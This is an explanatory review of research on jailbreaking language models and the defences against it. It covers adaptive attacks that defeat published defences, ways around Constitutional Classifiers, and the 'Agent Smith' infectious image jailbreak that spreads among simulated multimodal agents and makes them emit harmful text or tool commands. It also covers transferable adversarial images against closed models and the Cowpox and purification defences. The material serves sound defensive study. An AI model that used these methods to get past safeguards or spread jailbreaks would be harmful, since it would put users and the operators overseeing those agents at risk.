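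Most of the 12 defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and most now had rates above 90%. Circuit Breakers, the starting point for Du's lifelong training, failed on every test request. The lifelong defender was not among the 12. On a selection of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants in a competition with over 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them.

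Two of the defences, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, train a model to follow instructions in the trusted part of a prompt and treat the rest as data. They mainly target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else, such as an email. The adaptive attack on StruQ succeeded in every case, and the success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. The attacks on StruQ often imitated system messages in ordinary words. Stripping the real control markers from user text doesn't remove these imitations.

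Stand-alone detectors that screen prompts or answers also did badly. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their study tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence but did not compare how much effort it took, which matters a great deal to a company running a service.

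### Classifiers on deployed models

Anthropic has put most of its published effort into making such attacks harder. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about harmful and permitted content. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. The output classifier can stop many-shot jailbreaking because it looks for harmful content in the answer, regardless of how many examples the prompt contains. The first system needed 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

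Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers found ways around the earlier system. Some scattered a request through harmless-looking material, and others had the model disguise its answer. These tricks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The new system judges each answer together with its prompt. It checks the model's internal activity in every conversation, which takes very little computing, and sends the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries. It added only 3.5% as much computing overhead as Anthropic's comparison version of the older design.

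Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One attack worked on more than five of the questions, and none worked on all eight. An intermediate version of the system had let through five such attacks in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, the expected number in the final test would be 1.7, so a single success is not enough evidence that the final version is more robust. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across a whole range of harmful questions) for the intermediate version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

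Government testing has had similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that testers could bypass every system's safeguards in some way, but that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The institute's Xander Davies (2025) reported in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general capability barely predicted its resistance, which Davies attributes to how much developers invest in safeguards. The time needed may fall, since in February 2026 the institute announced an automated method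 for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on two smaller open-weight models with less elaborate protection, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Jailbreaks could still succeed on models that reliably refuse plain harmful requests. The benefit of each defence varied with the model and the attack, and some defences made models slower, less useful or more likely to refuse harmless requests. They also found that a filter can block an agent's harmful final answer after the agent has already planned unsafe steps, stored harmful content in memory or misused a tool.

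## How one image can spread a jailbreak among agents

An agent that stores harmful content in its memory can pass it to other agents. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied this risk in *Agent Smith*, a paper released in February and presented at ICML later that year. They simulated populations of multimodal agents, each built on a model that reads text and images, with a memory and sometimes tools. They call the attack an infectious jailbreak because compromised agents pass it on without further action by the attacker.

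### The simulated population

Each agent has a role, a text record of its last three exchanges and an album of ten images. The role includes a name, a personality and a hobby, so one agent is a snooty frog who likes nature. When the record or the album is full, each new item replaces the oldest. Most of the agents run on LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model from 2023.

In each round, the simulation randomly splits the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs them up. The questioner writes a short plan describing which picture to discuss, and a retrieval module picks the picture in its album that best matches the plan. The questioner then sends the picture and a question about it to the answerer, which replies. Both agents record the exchange, but only the answerer adds the picture to its album.

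An adversarial image has to meet three conditions to spread. The retrieval module must choose it regardless of the plan. The model must respond to it with the attacker's chosen harmful text, both when asking and when answering, regardless of the earlier conversation. The answering agent must then store it. The third condition always holds in the simulation because answering agents save every image they receive. The attacker has to meet the other two for agents and conversations they did not have access to when preparing the image.

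### When the infection grows and when it dies out

Gu and colleagues model the spread like that of a disease. Let $c$ be the share of agents carrying the image, $\beta$ the chance that a carrier infects a clean partner when it asks the question, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. With $N$ agents there are $N/2$ pairs. A pair has a carrier as questioner and a clean agent as answerer with probability $c(1-c)$, so each round produces $\tfrac{N}{2}\beta c(1-c)$ new carriers on average. Dividing by $N$ and subtracting the carriers that recover gives

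$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c .$$

The share stops changing when $c = 0$ or $c = 1 - 2\gamma/\beta$. If $\beta$ is greater than $2\gamma$, the share moves towards the second value from any starting point above zero. Otherwise the infection dies out. The factor of two arises because a carrier asks the question in only half of its rounds, so it infects an average of $\beta/2$ agents per round even when all its partners are clean.

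Suppose $\beta = 0.8$. If each carrier has a 0.1 probability of losing the image per round, the share of agents carrying it settles at $1 - 0.2/0.8$, or 75%. At a probability of 0.4, which is exactly the threshold, the share falls slowly to zero. Starting from half the population, about 4.5% would still carry the image after 50 rounds. At higher probabilities, the decline is exponential.

Early in an outbreak, almost every partner is clean, so the number of carriers multiplies by a roughly constant factor each round. The time needed to infect a population therefore grows with the logarithm of its size. With perfect transmission and no recovery, the equation implies that infecting a billion agents takes $2\ln 1000$, or about 14, more rounds than infecting a million. This slightly overstates the speed, because the equation treats time as continuous. The expected number of carriers can grow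 by a factor of at most 1.5 per round, so a thousandfold increase takes about 17 rounds.

### What happened in the simulations

Most of the experiments used 256 agents and placed the image in one agent's album. Gu and colleagues counted an agent as infected only if it produced the target text exactly. In the main tests, over 99% of the agents had produced it at least once by round 24, and about 98% or more produced it in that round. Encouraging the agents to have longer and more varied conversations slowed the spread only a little.

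Plain prompt injection, with written instructions placed in the chat history or visibly in a picture, infected no agents. Jailbreaking one agent per round would have reached only an eighth of the population after 32 rounds. The infectious image also reached nearly every agent in a mixed population, half running on LLaVA-1.5 and half on another open model, InstructBLIP. The team had prepared the image using both models, so this doesn't show that an image made for one model would spread among agents running the other.

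Some attempts failed when the team allowed only smaller changes to the image. In one case the infection grew very slowly, in another it suddenly collapsed, and in a third it stayed low. The image kept spreading in all three, but the agents carrying it often failed to produce the exact target text, and some wrote something similar or added irrelevant words. Most albums in a population can therefore contain the image even when few agents produce the target text.

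Smaller albums slowed the spread, as the equation predicts, because they push the image out sooner. With two pictures per album, 90% of the agents were infected at the same time after about 23 rounds, compared with 17 or 18 rounds with ten pictures. Randomly resizing, flipping and compressing pictures did not stop the infection, but the team had prepared the image for these changes and altered it more heavily.

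In the best-known result, the infection of a million agents, the team placed copies of the image in 1,024 albums to save computation, according to the description of the experiment. The abstract and the main chart instead describe an attacker who plants the image in one randomly chosen agent, after which nearly all the agents become infected within 27 to 31 rounds. A single carrier would need about 34 rounds to reach a million agents even if the spread never slowed, and about 41 to reach 99% of them as clean partners became scarce. Starting with the extra copies saved roughly 17 rounds. The logarithmic pattern still holds in theory, and the smaller runs did start from one carrier, but the million-agent run did not test the spread from a single carrier that its caption describes.

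### From the simulation to real agents

The attacker in these tests had white-box access to the model and the retrieval module, and 512 sample exchanges from a similar population. Someone who joins an open network with their own agent might have much of this information. Random pairing also helps the attacker, because any agent can eventually meet any other. The image would have fewer ways to spread if agents worked in a fixed sequence or passed on a written summary instead of the picture.

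The attack also works on models other than LLaVA-1.5. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) repeated it on InstructBLIP and two newer open models, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL. Without a defence, every agent became infected at some point on all three models. The infection figures for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP are identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error, so the Qwen2-VL result is more reliable evidence.

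Gu and colleagues also made agents produce a command in the format that programs use to call tools. The function in their demonstration only printed a message, so the test shows that the image can trigger a harmful command, but not that a real system would carry it out. In their impact statement, they acknowledge that the method and the released code could help attackers. They also warn that an attacker might hide the image in something as small as an app icon to target agents that operate computers by reading screenshots.

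Du's other work bears on whether an attacker really needs white-box access. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Du, Pang and others prepared images on public models and tested whether they also fooled models they treated as closed, including MiniGPT-4, which is in fact open. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, a team that again included Pang and Du, then tested commercial models. An attack succeeded if the model described the altered picture much as it described a different picture chosen by the attacker, according to a language-model judge. The table compares the best version of the 2023 method with the new one:

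| Closed model | 2023 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42.4% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 28.9% | 53.4% |
| Claude 3.7 | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.8% | 11.9% |

Newer models remain vulnerable, as Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, a follow-up without Du. When they retested the 2025 method on six commercial models from 2026, its average success rate was 39.7%. Their own method reached 75.0%, including 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8, and in August 2026 it still averaged 66.7% on five more recent models. In a smaller test, six techniques for cleaning up images before the model processes them only reduced the rate from 85.5% to an average of 68.8%.

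These are failures of image recognition rather than jailbreaks, because the models had no harmful request to refuse and a single wrong description counted as success. An infectious image must also be the one retrieved from each agent's album and must elicit the attacker's text in conversations with different histories. None of these studies tested that on closed models. Their results make white-box access look less essential for fooling a model, but don't show that an infection could spread among closed models.

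All the infections measured in these papers occurred in simulations, so it remains unclear whether a self-spreading jailbreak has ever affected deployed agents. Mia and colleagues classify communication between agents as a separate route for jailbreaks, but they consider the evidence for attacks through an agent's memory limited. Plain text failed in Gu and colleagues' tests, but Ma and colleagues cite later research in which malicious text prompts also spread between agents.

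### Spreading a cure

Gu and colleagues' equation gives defenders the target of reducing $\beta$ or raising $\gamma$ until $\beta$ is no greater than $2\gamma$. They left open how to do this in practice. In response, *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2025) introduced a defence that spreads through the population like the attack. It needs only a few defended agents, which helps when a defender can't modify other people's agents.

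A defended agent uses a language model to check its own outputs. When the check finds harmful text, the agent turns the picture responsible, or a harmless one, into a cure image. The retrieval module ranks the cure above the infectious image, but the cure leads to ordinary conversation. Other agents then retrieve the cure, discuss it and pass it on.

The cure's success depends on what happens when cured and infected agents meet. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that a cured questioner converts an infected answerer, and $\eta$ the chance that an infected questioner converts a cured answerer. Random pairing makes the two kinds of meeting equally common, so the share of cured agents grows whenever $\epsilon > \eta$. Wu and colleagues prove that the infection then eventually disappears, assuming that agents keep very long chat histories and almost never recover by themselves. They argue that defending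 is easier than attacking because a cure only has to be retrieved, whereas the attacker's image must be retrieved and also produce harmful text.

They tested the defence with four defended agents among 128. At round 50, 0% to 3% of the agents were infected, compared with 94% to 99% without the defence. But at the peak, 55% to 78% were infected at the same time, and 84% to 92% had been infected at least once by round 32. With 16 defended agents, the peak fell to nearly 40%. An infected agent with access to real tools could do damage before it recovers, so the final infection rate overstates how well the defence would work in such a system.

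Some of the reported figures can't be right, because several rows show more agents currently infected at round 16 than the total infected up to that point. The difference at round 50 is large enough that such errors are unlikely to reverse the main finding.

Wu and colleagues also considered an attacker who obtains the cure and uses it to make a stronger infectious image. When they released such an image after the first outbreak, it caused a second, much smaller outbreak. This is better evidence for the defense than a test against the original attack alone, although it covers only one way an attacker could adapt. The researchers acknowledge that defended agents tend to choose the same one or two cure images, which can make conversations monotonous.

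### Cleaning each agent separately

Ma and colleagues make that monotony their main objection. In their view, an agent that keeps returning to a cure image hasn't really recovered, because the cure has replaced the attacker's bias with another. They measure the variety of the pictures that agents retrieve by their entropy,

$$E = -\sum_I P(I)\log P(I),$$

where $P(I)$ is the share of retrievals that pick image $I$. Four retrievals of four different pictures give an entropy of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, while four retrievals of the same picture give zero. Under Cowpox, populations using LLaVA-1.5 kept on average between 69% and 78% of the retrieval entropy of a healthy population, depending on the attack.

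Their alternative, released in May 2026, is called Foresight-Guided Local Purification. Before talking to another agent, each agent simulates conversations using several invented personalities. A healthy agent's pictures and answers vary with the personality, while an infected agent keeps choosing the same picture and giving similar answers. The defence treats an agent as infected if the variety of its pictures and the variety of its answers both fall below thresholds set from healthy populations.

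The defence then has to find the image. A sudden change in the rehearsed conversations suggests that the infection is recent, so the defence deletes the newest picture and the latest exchange. If the conversations have hardly changed since the previous check, the image has probably been in the album for longer, so the defence splits the album in half and repeats the test on each half. It keeps dividing any suspicious part until it reaches a group of at most three pictures, which it deletes.

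In tests on 128 agents, four of them infected at the start, purification reduced the share of agents ever infected from over 95% to at most 5.47%, and to zero in most settings. Under Cowpox, nearly all the agents in the same tests became infected at some point. Purification preserved all the retrieval entropy with LLaVA-1.5, but only 81% on average with InternVL2.

Cleaning also removes some harmless images. In a separate test, the defence removed 97.7% of the planted images but kept only 80.6% of the benign ones. It wrongly flagged about 6% to 7% of healthy agents, and rehearsing with four personalities took twice as long as with one. Because every agent has to run the checks, purification suits a company that controls all its agents. Cowpox needs only a few agents to work, so it is a better fit for an open network where most agents belong to other people.

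Ma and colleagues argue that attackers would struggle to adapt, because an image has to produce repetitive behaviour to spread reliably, and that repetition makes it detectable. They did not test this. Gu and colleagues' equation implies that an image doesn't have to be retrieved every time. If carriers lose it with a probability of 0.1 per round, it can persist with any infection chance above 0.2. An attacker could try to improve an image's chance of passing the check by making it appear less often and leave the agent's behaviour more varied, though it would then spread more slowly.
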